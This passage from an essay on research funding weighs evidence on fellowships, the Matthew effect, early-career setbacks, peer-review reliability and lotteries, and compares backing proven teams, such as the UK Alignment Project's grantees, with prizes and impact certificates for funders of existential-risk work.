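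The same economists studied the NIH's standard research grants, which go to scientists who run their own projects. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011), they found that a grant of roughly $1.7 million also led to only one additional publication. A fellowship costs far less, so it is much better value on this measure.

Fellowships also kept some people in research. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) studied people who applied between 1996 and 2008. Winning a fellowship made them 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points more likely to obtain a standard NIH research grant later, which is a common sign of an independent career. That is one additional independent researcher for every 16 to 22 fellowships. Most of the fellows who became independent researchers would have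 done so anyway. MATS's figure of 80% of alumni in the field isn't comparable, because it counts all alumni in the field, including any who would have been there without the programme.

Some programmes seem to have had no effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compares young Russian medical scientists who won a grant with those who applied and lost. The winners' publications and citations grew no faster than the other applicants'. Combining these results with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark showed a small positive effect, but it seemed to come from scientists who already published often and were becoming more productive with age.

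### Winning makes it easier to win again

Recognised scientists tend to receive still more recognition, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. It is hard to detect, since good scientists would win repeatedly even if past awards had no effect. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) addressed this problem by comparing the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers in each competition of the main Dutch programme for young scientists. The programme gives recent PhDs €250,000 and funds strictly by rank.

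| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Were full professors in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Eight years after the competition, applicants who had narrowly won had received about €180,000 more from the large Dutch and European programmes than those who had narrowly lost, not counting the first grant. Applicants with neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list did not differ in this way. The gap was 40% of the whole difference between the best and worst applicants, so a good part of what looked like a difference in talent came from winning or losing the first grant almost by chance.

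After the award, winners just above the funding cutoff did not have measurably more publications or citations, or a higher h-index (a combined measure of the two), than applicants just below it. Bol and colleagues suggest that later committees took the first award as a sign of quality, or that the grant gave winners time to write better proposals.

Much of the gap arose because 60% of the narrow losers never applied for the mid-career grant, though most had stayed in academia and in the country. If they had applied as often as the winners, and succeeded at the same one-in-four rate as the narrow losers who did apply, about 15% would have won instead of 10%. Bol and colleagues propose telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost nothing. The Long-Term Future Fund rarely gave rejected applicants detailed feedback, and a newcomer who missed its threshold by a tenth of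 a point could easily have concluded that they weren't wanted in the field.

These results cast doubt on judging early grants by the money that grantees raise afterwards, as Scott Alexander was inclined to do with his first round. The Dutch programme more than doubled its winners' success in raising money, but did not improve their research by the usual measures. Some advantage for past winners is reasonable, because they are better on average. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) accepts this, but suggests that the advantage may be larger than differences in quality justify, and that early failure can demotivate people.

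### Narrow losers who stayed

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied junior scientists who applied for standard NIH grants between 1990 and 2005 and scored within five points of the funding line. They compared 561 narrow winners, whose grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, with 623 narrow losers. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten characteristics, including past publications, citations and earlier applications, and scores did not cluster suspiciously on one side of the line.

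Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the losers published as many papers as the winners over the next ten years, and their papers were cited more. In the first five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. The losers' papers averaged 18.8% more citations than the winners' in the first five years and 11% more in the next five.

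Wang and colleagues estimate that one narrow miss also led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. If the people who left were the weaker scientists, those who remained would look better even though nobody had improved. To test this, the team removed winners who had published many papers and few hits until the two groups had shrunk equally, and the losers were still ahead. They concluded that failure had probably taught people something or strengthened their resolve. They looked at changes of topic, collaborators and institution but couldn't find out how failure had helped.

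Over the first five years, unsuccessful applicants who stayed received on average only $270,000 less from the NIH than the winners, a fifth of a typical grant. In the next five years there was no significant difference. This helps explain why Jacob and Lefgren found that $1.7 million in grant money led to only one additional paper, because much of the work a standard grant pays for would have gone ahead with other funding.

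Wang and colleagues warn funders against putting obstacles in young scientists' way because of the people who left. Suppose that 80 of 100 narrow winners and 68 of 100 narrow losers stayed, and each published the same number of papers. The losers as a group would then have produced only about 3% more hit papers than the winners. If the gap were still 12 people but fewer than about 69 winners stayed, the losers would have produced fewer hit papers than the winners.

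### Who came back

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) tested both findings together in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, using nearly 110,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Canada, Britain, Austria and Luxembourg. They think the setback result reflects who chose to reapply. Suppose, for illustration, that strong scientists produce hits 20% of the time and weak ones 8% of the time. Winners stay or leave regardless of ability, but among the losers only the strong ones are confident enough to reapply. The returning losers would then have a higher hit rate than the remaining winners, even if winning or losing changed nobody's work.

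| | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 strong, 50 weak | 50 strong, 50 weak |
| Those who stay | 30 strong, 30 weak | 50 strong |
| Hit rate of those who stay | 14% | 20% |
| Hit rate after removing ten weak winners to match the numbers | 15.2% | 20% |

Wang and colleagues removed winners until the groups were equal in size, but this closed only a little of the gap, because the winners who stayed included too few strong people to match the losers.

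The data fit this explanation fairly well. Among people near the line who reapplied, the losers' papers published between their two applications had a citation score of 6.35, compared with 3.90 for the winners', where 1 is average for the field and year. But Traag and colleagues found no difference when they included everyone near the line, whether or not they reapplied. Before the first decision, the losers who reapplied had also scored slightly higher than the winners who reapplied, though that could be chance. The setback effect was clear at only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund, and over ten years it did not appear at any of them.

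This doesn't completely refute the American result. The NIH was not among the six funders, and Traag and colleagues had data only on average citations, not on individual hit papers. Wang and colleagues also looked for earlier differences between the winners and losers who stayed, and found none. Still, a funder would be unwise to expect rejection to improve applicants.

The Matthew effect replicated better, but it was smaller than in the Netherlands. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 20% of winners and 18% of losers later received a grant for more senior researchers, and even that gap is not conclusive. The gap was much larger at Luxembourg's research fund, which actively encourages follow-up applications. Traag and colleagues traced the effect mainly to winners applying more often. An average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning and a 29% chance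 after losing. Reviewers did not give past winners better scores. The study followed each applicant within only one funder, so losers who applied elsewhere were counted as not applying again.

The studies therefore conflict much less than they seem to. Winning a grant makes people more likely to apply again, which brings them more money. Many people are discouraged by losing, and those who continue tend to be good researchers.

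*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using newer British data and a different method. It analysed 814 people who reached the final stage for early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. Instead of using a cutoff, it gave more weight to winners and losers who resembled each other in age, institution, publications and earlier funding. This method can't correct for anything the panel saw that isn't in the records. Winners later received more research income, but overall they did not publish more and were not cited more. Women who won were cited more than women who lost, but men showed no such difference. Of the 24 women interviewed, 14 had taken maternity leave during their award, and women stressed how much the protected time had helped.

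Stavropoulou and Viney also excluded 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder. That makes sense for measuring an award's effect on a person, but a funder measuring its counterfactual impact should include them, because their success elsewhere is part of what would have happened without its money.

### Does more money buy more research?

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, asked whether a funder should give large grants to a few researchers or small grants to many. They compared the government grants of Canadian university researchers in three disciplines with four measures of their work over four years: the number of papers, total citations, citations of the most cited paper and the number of highly cited papers. Researchers with more money tended to do better, but the relationship was weak, and each additional dollar was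 generally associated with a smaller gain. Those who also had money from a second federal funder were no more productive than those who didn't.

This study did not compare researchers just above and below a funding cutoff, and people with large grants differ from people with small ones. But funders presumably try to give more to better researchers, which should make large grants look more productive than they are. A more serious problem is that counting papers gives equal weight to those from expensive and cheap experiments.

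Suppose that output grows with the square root of funding. Compared with one researcher who has $100,000, the same researcher with $400,000 produces twice as much, while four equally good researchers with $100,000 each produce four times as much in total. Splitting the $400,000 still produces more if the other three researchers are each more than a third as productive as the first.

A professor whose university pays their salary can do something useful with an extra $20,000, but someone who needs $40,000 to live on for a year can't do a year's work on a $20,000 stipend, and may not be able to start at all. Fortin and Currie's results are therefore a better argument against raising a grant from $100,000 to $400,000 than for cutting one from $40,000 to $20,000.

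A referee of the study by Traag and colleagues cited the Canadian result to argue for giving more people "multiple chances to be lucky". Shortening fellowships from five years to four, for example, would let a funder support a quarter more people with the same money. The referee acknowledged that this would also mean more time spent on applications and more stress from short contracts.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at large American research universities what they would do with a hypothetical grant, randomly varying its size and length. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. People without job security may not feel able to take risks even with a long grant. Professors offered larger sums tended to expand their current projects, while those offered smaller sums were more likely to try something unrelated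 to their existing work.

All these effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30% changed the professors' chance of choosing a given strategy by one or two percentage points. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to have it last another year. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design matters more for who applies than for what recipients do with it.

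The answers describe intentions. Professors also still have a job when a grant ends, so grant length probably matters much more to independent researchers who live on the grant. The result for people without tenure suggests that a funder that wants newcomers to try risky ideas may have to promise them something beyond the current project, such as a few months' notice before their funding ends.

### Can reviewers pick winners?

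Reviewers often disagree about the same application. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) imitated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement between reviewers on an application's quality, in either scores or written comments. An applicant's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed the proposal than on its content. However, all the applications had eventually won funding, and reviewers might well have agreed about much weaker ones.

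Review scores can be informative across thousands of applications even if they are noisy for any one of them. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants whose scores were one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 19% fewer high-impact papers. The relationship held after they controlled for the applicant's publications, past grants, institution and career stage, which suggests that reviewers noticed something that isn't on a CV.

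Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%, because by then the NIH was often funding only about one application in ten. Within that group, scores poorly predicted which grants would be most productive. Both analyses can be right, because reviewers can tell good applications from mediocre ones but are much less able to rank the good ones, which is what a funder with little money asks them to do. Neither analysis includes work by applicants the NIH rejected, so neither shows how many good projects the reviewers missed.

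Giving staff discretion over grants doesn't seem to improve selection. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* reports that reviewers' recommendations predicted good research and later independence more closely than the decisions of programme staff and institute leaders at the NIH. This is a mild reason for caution about regranting, which relies on individual discretion. But regrantors are supposed to choose people whose work they know personally, whereas NIH staff mostly had the same documents as the reviewers.

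### What to do when scores predict little

If scores and later results both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 between them means that the higher-scored of two applicants is the better one only 56% of the time. When MATS compared application information with mentors' later ratings, its results implied somewhat higher correlations, of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. At those levels, the higher-scored applicant would be the better one 59% to 70% of the time, but the estimates come from small samples and are probably optimistic.

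Even weak prediction can be worth paying for. Suppose a funder has 60 plausible applicants and can give 30 of them $35,000 each, or $1.05 million in total. A second review of all 60 at $1,000 each would cost $60,000, about 6% of that. If the value of applicants' work varies widely (with a standard deviation as large as the average) and review scores have a correlation of 0.2 with that value, funding the higher-scoring half raises the average value by 16% compared with choosing at random. The review would break even at a correlation of about 0.07. A funder that believes in hits-based giving expects even more variation, so it has less reason than most to give up on judgement.

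A funder can still spend too long on review, which keeps applicants waiting. Reviewers can usually tell within an hour whether an application is hopeless or might do harm. After several more hours, they may only be ranking good applications against each other, which Fang and colleagues found reviewers do badly.

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the clearly weak applications, accept the clearly strong ones and draw lots for those in between. Traag and colleagues suggest this might also reduce the effect of early decisions on reputations. Applicants would find it harder to see a rejection by random draw as a verdict on their ability, and other funders would have less reason to hold it against them. Somebody should check applications for harm before the draw, since a lottery could otherwise fund a careless project on pathogens that one good reviewer would have stopped.

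A lottery would also produce better evidence than a cutoff. Only luck would separate winners from losers, so a funder could measure the grant's effect across the whole middle group, not just among applicants near the cutoff. If 50% of winners and 35% of losers were working in the field two years later, a funder with about 170 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications in one year, so a fund of that size might need only a year or two of draws. Detecting an effect on rare, large successes would take much longer.

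When reviewers can't predict well which applicants will succeed, small trials are more promising than longer reviews or lotteries because they give a funder some work to judge. But in the earlier example of ten newcomers, the funder had to identify at least 53% of the strong ones through trials to do better than funding a proven team. None of these studies tested whether a few months of work predicts performance over the next five years, and reviewers who can't agree about a proposal might also disagree about an unfinished project.

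### How far this carries over to existential risk

Nearly all the scientists in these studies had research degrees, and many had university posts to fall back on. Most of the grants were also much larger than $35,000. If even a fellowship produces only one more paper and keeps about one more person in 20 on the path to an independent career, a funder of career grants should not assume that most of its successful recipients owe their careers to it. A grant may matter more to someone with no university or second funder to support them. Newcomers to nuclear risk are more likely to be in that position than newcomers to AI safety, who can now apply to several programmes.

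Outcomes are harder to measure too. Biologists publish in hundreds of journals and are often cited by people they have never met. AI safety researchers often publish on a single discussion site, where some readers also advise funders. Good work in biosecurity or policy may never appear in public. There is no agreed measure to replace citations. It is easy to count who stays in the field, but by that measure a mediocre researcher who stays is a success and a good one who leaves for a useful job in government is a failure.

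Existential-risk work has so few funders that an early decision could have a larger effect there than in science. A Dutch postdoc who narrowly missed a grant could apply to European programmes whose panels had no reason to know about the rejection. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators' shared comments about an applicant can carry over to the next round. Funders could offset some of this effect by telling applicants who narrowly missed that they were close and inviting them to reapply by a particular date.

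Nobody has yet compared people on either side of an existential-risk fund's threshold. The Long-Term Future Fund's scores look suitable, but often a single manager scored an application while knowing the threshold, and could have lifted a favourite over it by giving 2.6 instead of 2.4. Howell's study avoided this problem because officials ranked firms before they knew how many would win. The fund's hold on its weakest successful applications in the summer of 2023 may have accidentally created similar conditions. If managers scored those applications before they knew about the hold, they could not have adjusted the scores to keep a favourite out of it, so the cutoff for the hold would be a better place to make the comparison.

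## Backing people and teams with a record, and paying after results

A funder can back people who have already done well, or wait until the work exists and pay for it then. Both approaches waste less money on failures than guessing which newcomers will do well, but they favour people who could support themselves some other way while they produced their first results.

### What experience saves

Experienced researchers cost more, but the funder doesn't have to pay for their training. Suppose a newcomer costs $5,000 a month and spends the first six months learning, then produces as much as an experienced researcher who costs $9,000 a month and is productive from the first day. On a one-year grant, each productive month costs $10,000 from the newcomer and $9,000 from the experienced researcher. On a two-year grant, the newcomer's figure falls to about $6,700. The newcomer costs less per productive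 month on any grant longer than 13 and a half months, provided they stay in the field and turn out to be as good.

An established team also has a payroll, someone who can hire, and usually more than one project, so its staff can move to other work when an experiment fails. A funder can read what the team has produced and check whether it finished what it promised. That record probably helps predict how a new grant will go, since Sempere found that the Long-Term Future Fund's early grantees did better if they had done similar work before.

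The saving in review time is easier to measure. At Coefficient Giving, the average grantmaker is responsible for at least $10 million a year. That is about 13 AI safety grants of its typical 2025 size, or 286 grants of $35,000, more than one every working day. Spending a week on an unknown applicant could still do a lot of good, but it would delay much larger proposals.

### How the Alignment Project chose 60 teams

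The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, charities and AI companies to fund research on AI alignment. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The project began with over £15 million, and new partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

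| | Alignment Project, first round | Long-Term Future Fund, year to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | 878 |
| Shortlisted | 101 | No formal shortlist |
| Funded | 60 (at most 7.5%) | 263 (30%) |
| Average award | About £450,000 | About $34,600 |
| Main review | Outline, full proposal, expert reviewers and a board | Usually one manager, with the chair as second reader |
| Time to a decision | Up to ten weeks after the deadline, as planned | Median of about a month |

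Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first described their problem, timetable and budget in at most 1,200 words and listed five relevant pieces of past work. Shortlisted teams then had about four weeks to improve their plans with help from an expert called a research sponsor. Sponsors did not sit on the final panel because they might have favoured proposals they had helped write.

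Large grants make this much attention practical. If the Alignment Project's reviewers had spent an hour on each of 800 outlines and 20 hours on each shortlisted proposal, they would have spent 2,820 hours and awarded about £9,600 per hour. If the Long-Term Future Fund spent only an hour on each application, it awarded about $10,400 per hour. So the Alignment Project could have given every finalist 20 hours and still awarded at least as much per hour as the Fund. The lower acceptance rate is weaker evidence of careful selection, since it also depends on who applied and how much money was available.

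### What the rules mean for newcomers

Reviewers judged whether a project was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether its team was likely to deliver, based on expertise, experience and track record. A proposal had to pass on all five counts, so an excellent idea could not make up for a team that seemed unlikely to deliver.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that approval was "less likely" for career changers without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. The Alignment Project did not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. PhD students could work on a project, but could lead one only if the host institution employed them. Independent researchers could apply, usually through an organisation that would manage the grant for them.

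Payments came monthly in arrears and depended on progress reports, with an advance only in exceptional cases. This is easier for a university, which can pay salaries while it waits for the money, than for somebody who has just left a job and may not be able to pay the rent.

The minimum grant of £50,000 would also have been too large for a newcomer with a cheap project. It was more than the average grant at the Long-Term Future Fund. The AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000, had the same minimum and a similar two-stage review.

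The leaders of eight of the 60 projects give some idea of who won funding. The institute's announcement features LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, a project led by economics professors at Yale and MIT, and another led by two researchers at Stanford. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, one led by a professor and the other by an associate professor. Amii (2026), a Canadian research institute, reported awards to two holders of national research chairs. The eighth grant went to three principal investigators at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany.

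None of these eight leaders is a student or new to research, though a principal investigator can be only a few years past a PhD. The eight may not be representative, because institutions tend to publicise their best-known people. Even in a random sample of eight, finding no early-career leaders would be compatible with a true share of up to about 31%. The institute has published the full list of recipients, so someone could look up when each leader finished training.

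Junior researchers still benefit from these grants. The ELLIS grant pays for five people to work full-time for two years, and the project's rules allow spending on PhD students and postdocs. Many beginners would be better off with a salary and a supervisor than working from home on a stipend. However, they need the project leader to hire them, and they usually have to work on the leader's idea.

Many of the leaders are also new to AI alignment. The institute wanted people from fields such as economics and mathematics, including some who had never considered the subject. A Yale professor does not need a grant to stay in research, but may need one to spend two years on alignment instead of another subject. The difference the grant makes then depends on whether the professor would have worked on alignment anyway and whether they continue after the money runs out.

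The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and charities support, also backs established teams. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. Most were universities or existing research organisations. One was Apollo Research, whose founder credits MATS with its existence. A funder that waits for a record therefore relies on someone else to pay for the early work.

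Experienced organisations can also close. The Meridian Institute, which originally managed the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum had to take over the fund.

### Freedom for scientists who have already succeeded

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, is often cited as a model for backing proven people. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists HHMI appointed with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on standard NIH grants.

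HHMI supports a person, while a standard NIH grant pays for a particular project. Its appointments ran for five years, compared with about three for a typical NIH grant, and its first review was fairly lenient. Scientists whose appointments it did not renew got two more years of reduced funding, whereas NIH funding stopped when a grant was not renewed.

Azoulay and colleagues compared changes in the HHMI scientists' output with changes in the output of scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists before the appointments. They estimated that an appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. By these estimates, a scientist who would otherwise have published 100 papers, with five in the top 1%, would publish 139, with about ten in the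 top 1%. The HHMI scientists also published more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work, and they moved further into new topics.

Supporters of hits-based giving would hope for this result, but it isn't evidence for choosing experienced people over beginners. Both groups had excellent records, so the study measures the effect of HHMI's terms on people who had already succeeded. It would support choosing experienced people only if newcomers had been given the same terms and done worse.

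The effects of freedom and long support are also hard to separate from those of the other benefits of an HHMI appointment. HHMI scientists often had more money, and the title may have attracted better students and collaborators. HHMI may have recognised who was about to make a breakthrough, and adjusting for scientists' past papers cannot fully correct for this. HHMI's terms might work less well for people without tenure, since longer grants did not make them bolder in Myers and Tham's survey.

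The Alignment Project chose similarly accomplished people but gave them much less freedom. Its recommended projects last 6 to 24 months and have agreed deliverables, and monitoring typically includes monthly calls. These terms are reasonable for a government that must account for public money, but funders can't expect HHMI's results from a programme that copies only its preference for distinguished scientists. Funders could try some of HHMI's terms on newcomers. Two years of reduced funding would be expensive, but three months at $2,500 a month after a $5,000-a-month stipend ends might be affordable, at $7,500 in total.

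### Paying for success instead of promise

With retroactive funding, a funder pays for work after its results are known. In the simplest version, a prize, the funder announces what it wants, people do the work at their own expense, and the funder pays for the best results.

Impact certificates let investors fund a project before a funder pays for its results. The person planning the project issues a certificate that entitles its owner to any later reward, and an investor buys some or all of it. If the project succeeds, the funder buys the certificate from the investor, and if it fails, the investor loses the money.

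Suppose a project costs $30,000 and has a one-in-five chance of producing a result for which a funder would pay $200,000.

| | Grant | Prize | Impact certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the $30,000 | Funder | Researcher | Investor |
| Who bears the loss if the project fails | Funder | Researcher | Investor |
| Who receives the $200,000 if it succeeds | No later payment | Researcher | Investor, or both |
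| Funder's average cost per success | $150,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The investor pays $30,000 and gets back $40,000 on average. The researcher could keep a fifth of the certificate, and the investor's share would still be worth $32,000.

With certificates, the funder pays $50,000 more per success than with grants, but it no longer has to predict which projects will work. Grants would cost the same $200,000 per success if only 15% of the projects the funder chose succeeded, so certificates are worth the extra money if investors are good at choosing projects and the funder is not. The Survival and Flourishing Fund applies a similar principle when it refills a speculation grantor's budget, though its later rounds usually happen too soon to judge results.

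Certificates don't remove the difficulty of judging newcomers. An investor who thinks an unknown person has a 10% chance of success expects to get back $20,000 on a $30,000 investment, and will refuse. A former supervisor or employer might be able to judge the person's chances better, but may not have $30,000 to risk.

### Who can afford to compete for a prize

The AI Alignment Prize was an early test of prizes in this field. In the last two months of 2017, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano invited people to submit work on AI alignment. They had planned to give away $5,000, but received more than 40 entries and liked them so much that they gave $15,000 to six winners.

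The prize was a cheap way to find good work, at about $375 per entry ($15,000 across 40 entries). But that is too little to live on, and the top prize of $5,000 went to Scott Garrabrant, who already worked at MIRI. Entries fell to about a dozen per round by the second half of 2018. The prize seems to have worked better as a reward for people who already had time for research than as a way to give people that time.

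Max Harms's corrigibility prizes paid for work that already existed, so they can't have caused it. They may have helped some recipients to continue, and they could encourage other people who expect similar prizes from him or somebody else. He preferred lesser-known people, which shows that retroactive funding need not go to famous ones, but he could only choose among those who had managed to do the work without his money.

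A person with rich parents or a tenured job can spend six months competing for a $200,000 prize, but someone living on $5,000 in savings cannot, however good their chances are. Impact certificates are supposed to solve this, but they have had little testing in this field. In 2023 Scott Alexander and Manifund tried them with $20,000 for forecasting projects. That is enough to test whether the system works, but not to support many people for long.

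Investors also have to trust that the funder will still be there when the work is finished. If they see a one-in-five chance that it won't, the $40,000 they expect in the example falls to $32,000, which leaves almost no profit. The worry is realistic, since the FTX Future Fund collapsed within a year and the Long-Term Future Fund has closed. The Alignment Project announced that it would open applications for another round in the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year. A funder could remove much of this risk by putting the reward money in a separate account at the start.

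Retroactive funding can also reward recklessness. Suppose a $15,000 campaign has a 10% chance of doing $1 million worth of good and a 10% chance of doing $2 million worth of harm. On average, it does $100,000 of net harm. But if the funder pays $200,000 for success and nothing otherwise, an investor who puts up the $15,000 can expect $20,000 back on average, and will want to support the campaign because nobody charges investors for the damage. A funder could refuse to reward successful projects that looked too dangerous when they began, but it would then have to assess risks in advance, as ordinary grantmakers do.

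Paying after results also depends on having results that a judge can check. A prize can work for a mathematical proof or a tool that detects a particular kind of failure, but it is much harder to reward someone for preventing a pandemic or quietly persuading an official to drop a bad policy. Even two years after the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants, Sempere found very little information about a quarter of the projects he reviewed.

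### Young researchers or experienced professionals?

Some critics think funders of existential-risk work already rely too much on researchers, many of them young, and too little on experienced people from politics and other professions. In 2025, someone at an AI policy group that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund argued that staff at the main AI safety funders came overwhelmingly from academic-style research. The critic's best guess was that this background made the staff more comfortable with research, or better able to see its benefits, even when other work would do more good.

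If this is right, it could easily favour beginners. Somebody trained in research can read a graduate student's paper in an afternoon and form an opinion of it. They may have no idea how to judge a lobbyist with 15 years' experience whose best work happened in private meetings, so the student can look like the safer choice.

The critic had an obvious interest in the argument. A count of comparable applicants whom funders had accepted and rejected would be much better evidence. The critic acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert in April 2025 and that Longview Philanthropy was looking for an AI policy expert, but considered these efforts too modest.

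Funders don't favour beginners if we count money rather than grants. Open Philanthropy's career programme gave $6.7 million over three years, while Coefficient Giving recently approved about 24 times as much for a single new organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Adding its support for MATS and BlueDot would narrow the gap but not close it. Irving is an experienced researcher, so this example answers only the complaint about age. The complaint about lobbyists, campaigners and managers could still be correct.

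One proposal is to hire professional grantmakers from ordinary foundations and have part-time advisers help them with technical questions. The grantmakers would already know how to assess budgets, staffing and performance targets. Supporters think they could learn about AI safety faster than an AI researcher could learn to make grants. Others doubt that this would work when the funder has to design a new programme or find someone to start an organisation, because a grantmaker who doesn't know the subject may not notice what is missing.

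Hiring also takes up existing grantmakers' time. If they spend 40 hours finding someone who does 100 hours of useful work, they gain 60 hours, but if that person leaves after 20 hours, they lose 20. The Long-Term Future Fund struggled with this for years, and Caleb Parikh eventually concluded that full-time grantmakers rarely know a field deeply enough. Coefficient Giving seems more optimistic. In 2026 it advertised for at least ten grantmakers and generalists, and said that most of the roles did not require deep technical expertise.

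### When money follows reputation

The opposite worry is that funders give too much weight to experience and miss new ideas. In *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant quotes questions a funder might ask about an applicant, such as how competent they are and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. The participant had spent five to eight years suggesting projects to others, hoping somebody would take them on, and found this exasperating.

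The questions are sensible, but strangers have trouble answering them. References also depend on whom an applicant has worked for, and past funding may partly reflect luck, as the Dutch study of young scientists found.

Rules like the Alignment Project's make this worse for unusual ideas from people without experience. A student could ask a professor to lead the proposal, but professors are most likely to agree if they already like the idea. Ideas that contradict what senior people believe may therefore never reach a reviewer.

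Experienced people can also have new ideas. The Alignment Project attracted economists who study how to design rules and incentives, and they may see something that AI safety researchers have missed. HHMI's scientists moved into new topics after they were established. The risk of missing new ideas is greater when the experienced people all come from the same small field, because they probably learned the same assumptions.

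Funders could find out how often this happens by having reviewers score a project's idea before they see who proposed it. The Alignment Project already asks for a problem statement of at most 500 words, which is short enough that reviewers could read a few hundred with the names removed. If many of the best ideas are then rejected because of the team, the funder could look for experienced partners for those applicants, or offer them a few months' money to show they can do the work.
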